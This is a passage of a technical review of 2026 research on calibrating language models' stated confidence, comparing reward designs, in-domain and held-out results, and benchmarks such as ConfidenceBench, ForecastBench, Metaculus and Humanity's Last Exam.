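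These held-out tests compared the trained model only with the untrained model and the probe, and the paper reports neither Brier nor log scores, so we can't tell from it whether the log score transfers better than squared error. Damani and colleagues tested a similar design with squared error. They first trained a model on correctness, then rewarded only its analysis and confidence. Its held-out Brier score was 0.27, worse than the 0.21 from training accuracy and confidence together. The model was already overconfident when the second stage began, which may partly explain the worse score.

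### Four alternatives from 2026

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) train the main model on correctness alone and use a small companion network to estimate confidence. They train the companion with squared error to predict, from the main model's hidden states, which of the answers it writes during training are right. In one version, the target for a wrong answer is 0, and the target for a right answer is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeeded. These targets bias the companion's confidence downward. For example, if half the attempts at a question succeed and the companion can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, the average target is 0.25, not 0.50.

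*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* replaces the right-or-wrong outcome with a target probability. The researchers sample several answers to each question, measure how much their meanings vary, and use Platt scaling to turn the result into a probability of error $u^*$. If the model states a probability of error $u$, its reward is

$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |u-u^*|).$$

Absolute distance would encourage exaggeration if the target were 0 or 1, but here the target is a probability. However, every answer to a question has the same target, so the reward does not directly train the model to distinguish its right answers to that question from its wrong ones.

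On-policy distillation creates overconfidence in another way. The model learns to imitate a copy of itself that can see extra information, such as a worked solution. This information makes the copy nearly certain, and the model learns the same certainty without having the information. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copy's confidence with the model's own success rate on unaided attempts, typically eight, but still trains the model to imitate the copy's reasoning.

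Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the Brier reward but also ask the model how confident it is in its reasoning, $r$. They subtract a multiple of $(q-r)^2$ from the reward for a right answer and a multiple of $r^2$ from the reward for a wrong one. If both multiples are $\lambda$, setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives $r = pq$ and

$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}.$$

When $\lambda = 1$ and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 40% confidence maximizes the expected reward. The additional terms therefore make the reward improper and encourage underconfidence.

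The next table gives held-out results, with the new method's score first in each pair. The distillation results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Trained on → tested on | Rival | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion network | Mathematics → five factual datasets | Brier reward | 0.104, 0.354 | not reported |
| Entropy-based target | Factual questions → school mathematics | Squared error alone | 0.032, 0.333 | not reported |
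| Distillation with success rates | Tool use → chemistry | Plain distillation | 0.358, 0.599 | 0.365, 0.591 |
| Distillation with success rates | Chemistry → tool use | Plain distillation | 0.307, 0.329 | 0.315, 0.331 |
| Reasoning confidence, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → six datasets | Brier reward | 0.16, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.28 |
| Reasoning confidence, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics → six datasets | Brier reward | 0.17, 0.22 | 0.23, 0.26 |

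Much of the companion's advantage comes from using a separate network. When Ni and colleagues trained the same kind of network after the main model had finished learning, its held-out ECE was 0.176, about half that of the Brier reward. Training it on answers from throughout the main model's training lowered the ECE further, to 0.104. However, the separate classifiers of Damani and colleagues never beat the Brier reward on average held-out scores. Their linear probe on hidden states did even worse after HotpotQA training, with a Brier score of 0.38, so it is unclear whether separately trained confidence generally transfers better. A companion also needs access to hidden states and doesn't change the confidence that the chat model itself writes.

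The entropy-based target has the most striking result but the weakest evidence, which comes from one model and one held-out dataset. Its AUROC there was 0.667, almost the same as the 0.669 of the reward it was compared with, so its advantage is entirely in calibration. The model's usual confidence may happen to match that dataset's difficulty, just as near-certainty happened to suit CommonsenseQA. The comparison also used squared error on fixed answers rather than the combined reward for correctness and confidence.

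For distillation, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the Brier reward only in-domain. On held-out tests, they compared it only with plain distillation and the untrained model. On chemistry, their model's average confidence was 33% and its accuracy was 44%, a gap of 11 points, but its ECE was 0.358, so much larger errors in both directions mostly cancelled out in the average. Its Brier score was 0.365, much worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. The small gain on tool use means little, because the published accuracies are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test had only 68 questions.

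The gains from reasoning confidence are smaller but better supported. Lee and Lee trained their own versions with the Brier reward for comparison and found an improvement on three models. For one of them, a version of Llama, the held-out Brier score fell from 0.30 to 0.25. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was 0.54 with either reward, so the gain came from calibration. The built-in push towards underconfidence may explain some of this gain, since these models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Even so, Qwen's Brier score of 0.26 was worse than the average of at most 0.25 it would have had if its confidence in every answer had equalled its accuracy on that dataset.

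### The cost in accuracy

In theory, the Brier reward does not reduce accuracy, because the answer most likely to be correct also has the highest expected reward. Damani and colleagues found that it lowered in-domain accuracy only slightly compared with correctness-only training, by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 points on mathematics. Other teams found larger losses when they used the Brier reward as a baseline for their own methods: 2.0 points on mathematics (Lee and Lee), 8.7 on science and 3.8 on tool use (Zhang and colleagues), and 9.9 on mathematics (Ni and colleagues).

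Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, which could explain some of the difference. The 9.9-point loss also comes almost entirely from four competition sets of 30 to 45 problems each. The loss was 0.4 points on the fifth set, which has 500 problems.

The weak incentive on hard questions could also reduce accuracy, because a model that has learned to state low confidence on them earns little extra reward for answering them correctly. But the largest drop in accuracy, 22 points, was on a competition set where the model rewarded only for correctness got 86% right, so the weak incentive can't be the whole explanation. A developer who adds a confidence term to the reward should compare accuracy with and without it, including on the hardest questions the model will face.

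## What held-out scores show that in-domain scores hide

A model can do well on an in-domain calibration test for reasons that no longer apply when the questions change. *CALIBER* shows this well because it compares seven variants of one model under nearly the same conditions. Researchers at Cohere trained on 30,000 mathematics problems, chose each variant's checkpoint by its results on mathematics, and then tested the same checkpoints on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They ran the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model.

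### Seven variants of one model

The variants differ in when the model states its confidence and in the target that the reward compares it with. During training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. If $y_j$ is the outcome of attempt $j$, its success rate on the problem is

$$t_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32} y_j.$$

The natural target for a confidence stated before reasoning is the model's success rate on the problem. A confidence stated after reasoning concerns a particular answer, so its natural target is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the model solves a problem on 24 of 32 attempts, the target before reasoning is 0.75 every time, while the target after reasoning is 1 on 24 attempts and 0 on the other eight. The reward falls with the squared distance between confidence and target.

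CALIBER asks for both confidences and gives each its natural target. RLCR is the Brier reward described in the previous section. The variants marked "lite" simplify published methods. For example, CoCA-lite follows *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and DCPO-lite follows *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). The table gives ECE for the 30B model. Unless stated otherwise, CALIBER's scores here and below are for its confidence after reasoning.

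| Variant | Target for the confidence | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| RLVR | None (rewards correctness only) | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | After reasoning: outcome | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| COREA-lite | After reasoning: success rate | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.492 |
| CoCA-lite | Before reasoning: success rate | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
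| DCPO-lite | After reasoning: average of the two | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
| CALIBER | Before: success rate; after: outcome | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

On mathematics, the five variants with a confidence target all have an ECE between 0.022 and 0.039. With 1,000 questions, one response per question, and answers spread evenly over five bins, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance, so these in-domain scores give little reason to prefer any of the five. On GPQA, their ECEs range from 0.025 to 0.190.

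### A near-perfect ECE from a constant

CoCA-lite had the second-lowest ECE on mathematics, but its AUROC there was 0.508, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers say this is consistent with a nearly constant confidence. The published figures are enough to estimate that constant, because average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE if the model is overconfident in every bin, and accuracy minus ECE if it is underconfident in every bin.

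| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | Brier score of a constant 0.805 | Published Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 80.5% | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 80.4% | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 80.4% | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 80.5% | 0.618 | 0.618 |

A single constant confidence of about 80% reproduces all four of CoCA-lite's Brier scores to three decimal places. The model seems to have stated about the same confidence whether it got 83% of the questions right or 5%.

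This is an inference from the published figures, and it assumes that the model was slightly underconfident on mathematics. Overconfidence would imply an average confidence of 85% on mathematics, which fits that score equally well but doesn't fit the scores on the other three datasets. The paper also reports that CoCA-lite's confidences all fell into one or two bins. They can't have been exactly constant, because the AUROC on GPQA was 0.571. But on TriviaQA, where confidence had no relation to correctness, a standard deviation of more than about three percentage points would have raised the Brier score above the published value.

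CoCA-lite's ECE was low on mathematics because its stated confidence of 80% happened to be close to its accuracy there. The problem was already visible in the in-domain AUROC, without a held-out test.

The CALIBER paper describes a similar problem in its own method, which suggests why the confidence collapsed. All 32 attempts at a problem share one success rate, so if the model states nearly the same confidence each time, the confidence reward is nearly the same too. The differences in total reward that drive training then come mostly from correctness, and the model learns little about confidence. To avoid this, CALIBER starts by rewarding only the format and the confidence stated before reasoning, for 400 of 500 steps at 7B and 100 at 30B.

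The original CoCA method avoids the problem by giving the confidence and the answer separate rewards, each affecting only its own tokens. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on mathematics alone, and its ECE on factual questions fell from 0.66 to 0.14. The collapse is therefore evidence about the simplified variant, not about CoCA itself.

### A confidence level carried over from training

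A model whose confidence varies can still fail in this way, but less severely. The next table shows average confidence for the two CALIBER models, calculated from the published averages for right and wrong answers.

| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B: accuracy | 82% | 58% | 57% | 5% |
| 30B: confidence before reasoning | 93% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| 30B: confidence after reasoning | 83% | 59% | 68% | 45% |
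| 7B: accuracy | 78% | 38% | 63% | 5% |
| 7B: confidence before reasoning | 75% | 52% | 59% | 37% |
| 7B: confidence after reasoning | 77% | 43% | 71% | 35% |

The 30B model's confidence before reasoning fell by only five points from mathematics to SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell by 77. Its confidence after reasoning followed the drop in accuracy much more closely, but was still 40 points too high on SimpleQA.

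The researchers suggest that CALIBER's final confidence transfers relatively well because stating a confidence first may make the model judge whether it can solve the question, using cues such as the subject and format. The 7B results fit this idea, but the 30B results count against it. The 30B model's first confidence barely differed between datasets, yet its final confidence on GPQA was close to its accuracy.

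Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace the problem to the confidence prior, the distribution of confidences a model states before reinforcement learning begins. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses to mathematics problems had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

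Reinforcement learning has difficulty changing this because it learns only from values that the model tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $\bar u$ the average reward over all values. The gradient for that value's raw score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.9 on 98% of attempts and 0.3 on the other 2%. Stating 0.3 gives a much higher expected reward under squared error, but the gradient towards it is only 0.007. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.09, about 13 times as large.

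Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the Brier reward. Its accuracy fell 39 points, from 91% on MATH-500 to 52% on the harder MinervaMath, but its average confidence fell by less than 10 points. ECE rose from 0.075 to 0.231. The researchers count both test sets as in-domain, so a model's confidence can fail to adjust to harder problems even within one subject.

They also report that ECE fell during training while AUROC got worse. On the mathematics test sets, however, average AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after. AUROC may look worse during training because the method discards problems that the model always or never solves, which leaves the ones where right and wrong answers are hardest to tell apart.

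CalibSFT broadens the model's narrow prior over confidence values before reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes the model on its own responses, replacing each stated confidence with the average of the answer's outcome and the model's success rate on that question. The training data contains equal numbers of examples at each confidence value, from near 0 to near 1. With CalibSFT, the Brier-reward model's average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight held-out datasets. The held-out gain is strong evidence that the narrow prior was part of the problem, though much of the held-out error remains unexplained.

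### Discrimination that does not transfer

A model can also learn to recognise its mistakes in one domain but not in another, as the 7B CALIBER model did. The skill scores in the table use the model's own accuracy on each dataset as the reference.

| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before training | 0.644 | 0.584 | 0.763 | 0.592 |
| AUROC after training | 0.806 | 0.585 | 0.809 | 0.669 |
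| Brier skill after training | 24% | −4% | 26% | −243% |

Training improved discrimination greatly on mathematics and somewhat on the two factual datasets, but not at all on GPQA. The model's Brier score on GPQA still fell from 0.415 to 0.246, almost entirely because its confidence dropped closer to its actual accuracy. Anyone using that confidence to decide which science answers to check would gain very little from the training.

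The five 7B variants with a confidence target all had positive skill on mathematics, but none of the 7B variants did better than its own constant forecast on GPQA. The failure is not inherent in the method, since CALIBER at 30B had an AUROC of 0.731 and a skill of 16% on GPQA.

CalibSFT alone, without reinforcement learning, improved discrimination on mathematics, raising average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80, but worsened it on the held-out datasets, where average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Held-out ECE still nearly halved, from 0.469 to 0.255, so a tester who reported only ECE would have seen an improvement on both mathematics and the held-out datasets.

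Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measure discrimination as the share of answers a user could accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong. Their method, CARE, rewards the model when its confidence is on the right side of an acceptance threshold, which they calculate from a batch of its answers. After training on HotpotQA, the share a user could accept was 75% on new HotpotQA questions but averaged only 24% across six held-out datasets.

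Part of this drop comes from accuracy rather than confidence, because accuracy fell from 88% to 58% and left fewer right answers to accept. With a perfect ranking, the user could have accepted about 92% of HotpotQA answers and 61% of the held-out ones. CARE therefore achieved about four-fifths of what was possible in-domain and two-fifths on held-out data.

*EpiCaR* (2026) found the opposite result when it trained models on one mathematics dataset and tested them on another, GSM8K. Some variants had a high AUROC but also a high ECE. A correction fitted on a few graded answers could help those variants but could do little for the 7B CALIBER model on GPQA.

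### Variants that tie in-domain and separate elsewhere

*CALIBER* tests its central idea by swapping the two targets, so that the confidence before reasoning is trained on the individual outcome and the confidence after reasoning on the success rate. The table gives ECE.

| Dataset | 7B, swapped | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, swapped | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
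| GPQA | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.529 | 0.296 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

At 7B, the swapped version scored slightly better than CALIBER on mathematics in ECE, Brier score and accuracy, so a developer with only that test would have had good reason to choose it. But CALIBER had the lower ECE on all three held-out datasets, although the swapped version had a slightly better Brier score on GPQA (0.241 against 0.246).

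The 30B comparison is harder to interpret, though it looks more decisive, because the training schedule may account for some of the difference. The swapped run trained for 400 steps on its first objective and 100 on the full one, while the 30B CALIBER model trained for 100 steps in the first stage and 400 in the second.

In-domain Brier scores can also be misleading. Among the 30B variants, RLCR had the best Brier score on mathematics (0.110, against 0.115 for CALIBER). On GPQA it scored 0.260, worse than CALIBER's 0.205 and worse than the 0.245 it would have scored by giving its overall GPQA accuracy as its confidence on every question.

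The ranking of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared nearly reversed between mathematics and the held-out datasets. DCPO and CoCA are the full methods, and Rewarding Doubt is the clipped log-score reward from the previous section. The table gives average ECE.

| Method | Mathematics | Held-out | Mathematics, with CalibSFT | Held-out, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 | 0.104 | 0.173 |
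| RLCR (Brier reward) | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt (log score) | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.241 | 0.185 | 0.189 |

Of the four methods in the table, the two with the lowest ECE on mathematics had the highest ECE elsewhere. A fifth method, C3RL, had the worst ECE both on mathematics and elsewhere when used without CalibSFT.

In the middle rows, Rewarding Doubt, which uses the log score, does better on held-out data than the Brier reward. The scoring rule may not be the reason, because Rewarding Doubt also trains correctness and confidence in separate stages. Its advantage disappeared with CalibSFT, so the starting distribution of confidences seems to have mattered more than which proper score the developers used.

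Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also found a difference between two methods that appeared only out of domain. Their method reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a written number, and they compared it with a Brier reward. The two methods had matching ECE on code when both were trained on code, but the Brier reward's ECE on code was clearly higher when both were trained on mathematics.

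### Averages that hide a bad domain

Reporting only the average over several held-out datasets can still mislead. The 30B CALIBER model's average held-out ECE is 0.178, but its ECEs on the three datasets are 0.025, 0.111 and 0.399. It was well calibrated on the first dataset, but on the third it stated 45% confidence and was right 5% of the time. The average hides this difference and makes the model look moderately overconfident on all three.

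An average over several held-out datasets can still hide large differences between them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, after CalibSFT, Rewarding Doubt had an average ECE of 0.189 over eight held-out datasets. Its ECE was 0.014 on HotpotQA and 0.346 on WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions. Someone using the model for questions like those in WebQuestions would face nearly twice the average calibration error.

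A low ECE on a single dataset can also be misleading. On DROP, the reading test, DCPO without CalibSFT had an accuracy of 83% and an ECE of only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.59. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ECE to confidences that clustered around the model's accuracy, much as CoCA-lite's did on mathematics. DCPO's ECE on WebQuestions was 0.570.

An average across datasets can also differ from the result on every one of them. Rodriguez and Rohrbach report that, for a model trained on correctness alone, a user could accept an average of 33.3% of answers across three mathematics sets while keeping errors to 10%. On one of the sets, the user could accept none, because the model output only four different confidence values and at least a third of the accepted answers were wrong at every threshold. The average was still 33.3% when the permitted error rate rose to 30%, probably because the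 user could accept every answer on the easiest set and none on the other two.

### What else could explain the held-out results

SimpleQA is a poor test of whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because nearly all the answers are wrong and any shift towards low confidence improves the Brier score. At 30B, DCPO-lite had a better Brier score on SimpleQA than CALIBER (0.193 against 0.214) despite a lower AUROC (0.599 against 0.673). Its average confidence was about 2.5 percentage points lower than CALIBER's. Subtracting 2.5 points from each of CALIBER's confidences would have lowered CALIBER's Brier score to about 0.195, removing nearly all of the difference.

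At 7B, CALIBER had the same accuracy and AUROC on SimpleQA as DCPO-lite but a Brier score of 0.163 instead of 0.382, so the whole gain came from lower confidence. The model did adjust its confidence to the dataset, averaging 77% on mathematics, 71% on TriviaQA and 35% on SimpleQA. However, a forecast of 5% for every SimpleQA answer would have scored better, at 0.048.

A worse Brier score may also reflect harder questions. The 30B CALIBER model's score rose from 0.115 on mathematics to 0.170 on TriviaQA, but its accuracy also fell from 82% to 57%. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored 0.150 on mathematics and 0.245 on TriviaQA. The model's skill, the percentage by which its score is lower than that baseline, improved from 23% to 31%. ECE has a related weakness. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* notes that it can fall during training just because accuracy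 improves.

Testing differently trained models on the same questions helps separate the effect of training from the effect of question difficulty. Fan and colleagues did this with three training runs per method. The table gives their results for the Brier reward.

| Test questions | Trained on | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 55% | 0.075 | 0.146 |
| Code | Mathematics | 50% | 0.228 | 0.229 |
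| Mathematics | Mathematics | 68% | 0.159 | 0.171 |
| Mathematics | Code | 52% | 0.170 | 0.186 |

Training on mathematics instead of code tripled ECE on the code questions, although it lowered accuracy by only five points. The questions were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the increase. On the mathematics questions, training on code instead of mathematics lowered accuracy by 17 points but barely changed ECE. Calibration therefore transferred much better from code to mathematics than from mathematics to code, and testing only one direction would have given a misleading picture of how well the method transfers.

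*CALIBER*'s three held-out datasets are a small sample of the domains a user might care about, and one of them, GPQA, has only 198 questions. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an ECE of 0.04, so the 30B model's 0.025 on GPQA is partly luck. All the variants were also trained on mathematics, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the training domain matters.

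The choice of datasets can change the result more than the choice of method. DCPO's average ECE over Wang and colleagues' eight held-out datasets was 0.324. Testing on only the three most favourable would have given an average of about 0.14, and testing on only the three least favourable would have given about 0.54.

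## Testing models whose training data are unknown

The held-out tests described so far depend on knowing what developers tuned a model on. The CALIBER variants, for example, were tuned on mathematics problems, so trivia was a new domain for them. Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can tell which domains are new to their commercial models. Contract law may be new to a model, or its developer may have commissioned thousands of practice questions about it. Testers usually can't compare the model before and after tuning either, because companies rarely release the base models behind their commercial products.

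Confidence is also harder to measure. As Wang and colleagues note, companies often restrict access to token probabilities, so testers mostly ask for a stated confidence. The Brier score works as usual with stated confidences, but rounding and clipping make the log score less useful.

A tester can still make sure a model hasn't seen the answers by writing new questions or by asking about things nobody knows yet.

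### Private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Mathematics questions need several exact steps. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book. "Unknowable" questions ask for details such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen commercial models answered every question three times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 each time.

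The benchmark compares models with someone who guesses among the four options and honestly reports 25% confidence. The guess is right a quarter of the time, so the expected Brier score is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-0.25)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.25)^2 = 0.1875.$$

Five of the 15 models scored worse than this. The table shows some of the results, with skill calculated against a constant forecast equal to each forecaster's own accuracy.

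| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 28% |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −48% |

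The first three forecasters have nearly the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the most questions right, while the human tester got fewer right but gave more informative confidences. Comparing a model's Brier score with a guesser's can mislead in the same way. A guesser scores fairly well because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 67% chance. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than a guesser, but its confidences were better than giving every answer the same confidence.

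Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly on every measure. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the answers it gave with high confidence were often wrong. It was one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

Part of the skill in the table comes from telling the four categories apart. The human tester got 88% of the mathematics questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable questions. Reporting those four rates as confidences would have scored 0.157, against 0.224 for a constant, a skill of 30% without any judgement about single questions. (The four rates average 66%, not the published 70.5%, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

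On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25% but were right more often, probably because some options were more plausible than others. For example, a kiosk is more likely to be green than pink. This underconfidence has little effect on the Brier score. If a model were right 40% of the time, stating 25% instead of 40% would raise its score on those questions by only 0.0225.

The benchmark scores a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse hard questions. But this rule can reward refusing. If a model's stated confidence equals its chance $p$ of being right, its expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$ if it answers and 0.1875 if it refuses, so refusing gives a better (lower) score whenever $p$ is between 25% and 75%. Many refusals were also unrelated to confidence, since OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models often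 declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. If its published Brier score of 0.133 excludes these failures, the rule would raise it to about 0.143.

One person wrote all the questions, and one volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, provided the human result. The difference of 0.002 between that volunteer and the best models is far smaller than the sampling error of a 200-question test, so the result doesn't show that models have overtaken people. Although the questions are private, developers may have trained their models on many similar puzzles, which would make the benchmark closer to an in-domain test.

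### Events that have not happened yet

Forecasting benchmarks collect a model's probabilities for future events and score them once the outcomes are known, so the outcomes can't have been in the training data. This is safer than asking about past events that happened after the model's stated training cutoff, because later tuning may have added newer facts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, and its "dataset" questions come from templates applied to series such as share prices and economic statistics. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard converts Brier scores to an index on which 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. These three points fit the formula $1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}}$, so a Brier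 score of 0.09 would become 70%.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 on questions where market prices scored 0.06, and a model scored 0.10 on questions where market prices scored 0.09. The superforecasters have the better raw score, but the model came closer to the market. This comparison assumes that the market was equally good at forecasting both times.

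The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier analysis, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and that the trend suggested models would catch up around November 2026. Models probably caught up sooner. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no model had done before.

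Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in disputing this, but one of its objections in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* is relevant to distribution shift. Developers now know the templates and sources of the dataset questions and can train on them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. A question about a future event can therefore still be of a type that is well within a model's training distribution.

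Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the comparison across years by giving AI bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions in the same season and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Its head-to-head score is based on the log score. On yes-or-no questions it is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}.$$

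In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots averaged −20, meaning it assigned the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported −1.25 over 99 questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the newest result, −0.26. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points, so a real lead of six points for either side would be compatible with the data. The top four individuals were all professionals.

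Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places. The best AI systems and the best human forecasters were therefore too close to rank on ordinary forecasting questions in late 2026.

Most of the leading systems add other components to chat models. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Metaculus also enters simpler bots, which each give one model a fixed prompt and a summary of the news, but none of these simpler bots reached the top ten in spring 2026. A probability from a chat model alone may therefore be worse than the leading bots' forecasts.

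The results also provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar types of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies the main open problem as how far this success extends to types such as conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. A good forecasting score is even weaker evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers, because whether an answer is correct is a different event to forecast.

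### Problems that nobody has solved

A model can also forecast whether it will solve an open conjecture, which has no known answer. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them until 1 September.

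An audit found that 87 conjectures were open and clearly stated when the model made its forecasts. The model solved nine of them, with proofs checked by computer. That is a remarkable mathematical result, but the model was overconfident, with an average forecast of 62% and a success rate of 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.093.

Almost all of the excess is calibration error. Subtracting 51 percentage points from every forecast would have lowered the score to about 0.087, slightly better than the constant forecast's. The model solved two of the 42 conjectures it gave a 50–59% probability and three of the eight it gave 80–89%. Its AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes the standard error is about 0.10, so this is modest evidence that its forecasts distinguished the conjectures it solved from those it didn't.

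The model selected the problems itself, which may exaggerate its overconfidence. Even if its estimates were noisy but right on average across all open problems, those above 50% would tend to be too high. A mathematician who asked the model which problems to attempt would get the same overestimates. The study covers only one model and one field, but it shows that stated confidence can be badly wrong on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

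### Calibration figures on a public exam

Companies themselves now rarely publish calibration results, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found. The most current figures come from a third party, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers more than 50 models. It uses stated confidence and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\big(\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big)^2}.$$

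This is the square root of Murphy's reliability term. Like ECE, it is not a proper score.

The RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can be at most the accuracy plus the RMS error. The table shows five rows of the leaderboard from late November 2026. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists the same figures for the three named models.

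| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 54.8% | 39 points | 94% |
| Second | 46.5% | 20 points | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points | 83% |

The second model had a calibration error of 20 points, compared with 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Both were equally accurate on the same exam, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap, and the second model is better calibrated on this exam. It is unknown whether its confidence helps to identify wrong answers, because a constant confidence of 67% would also give an error of 20 points.

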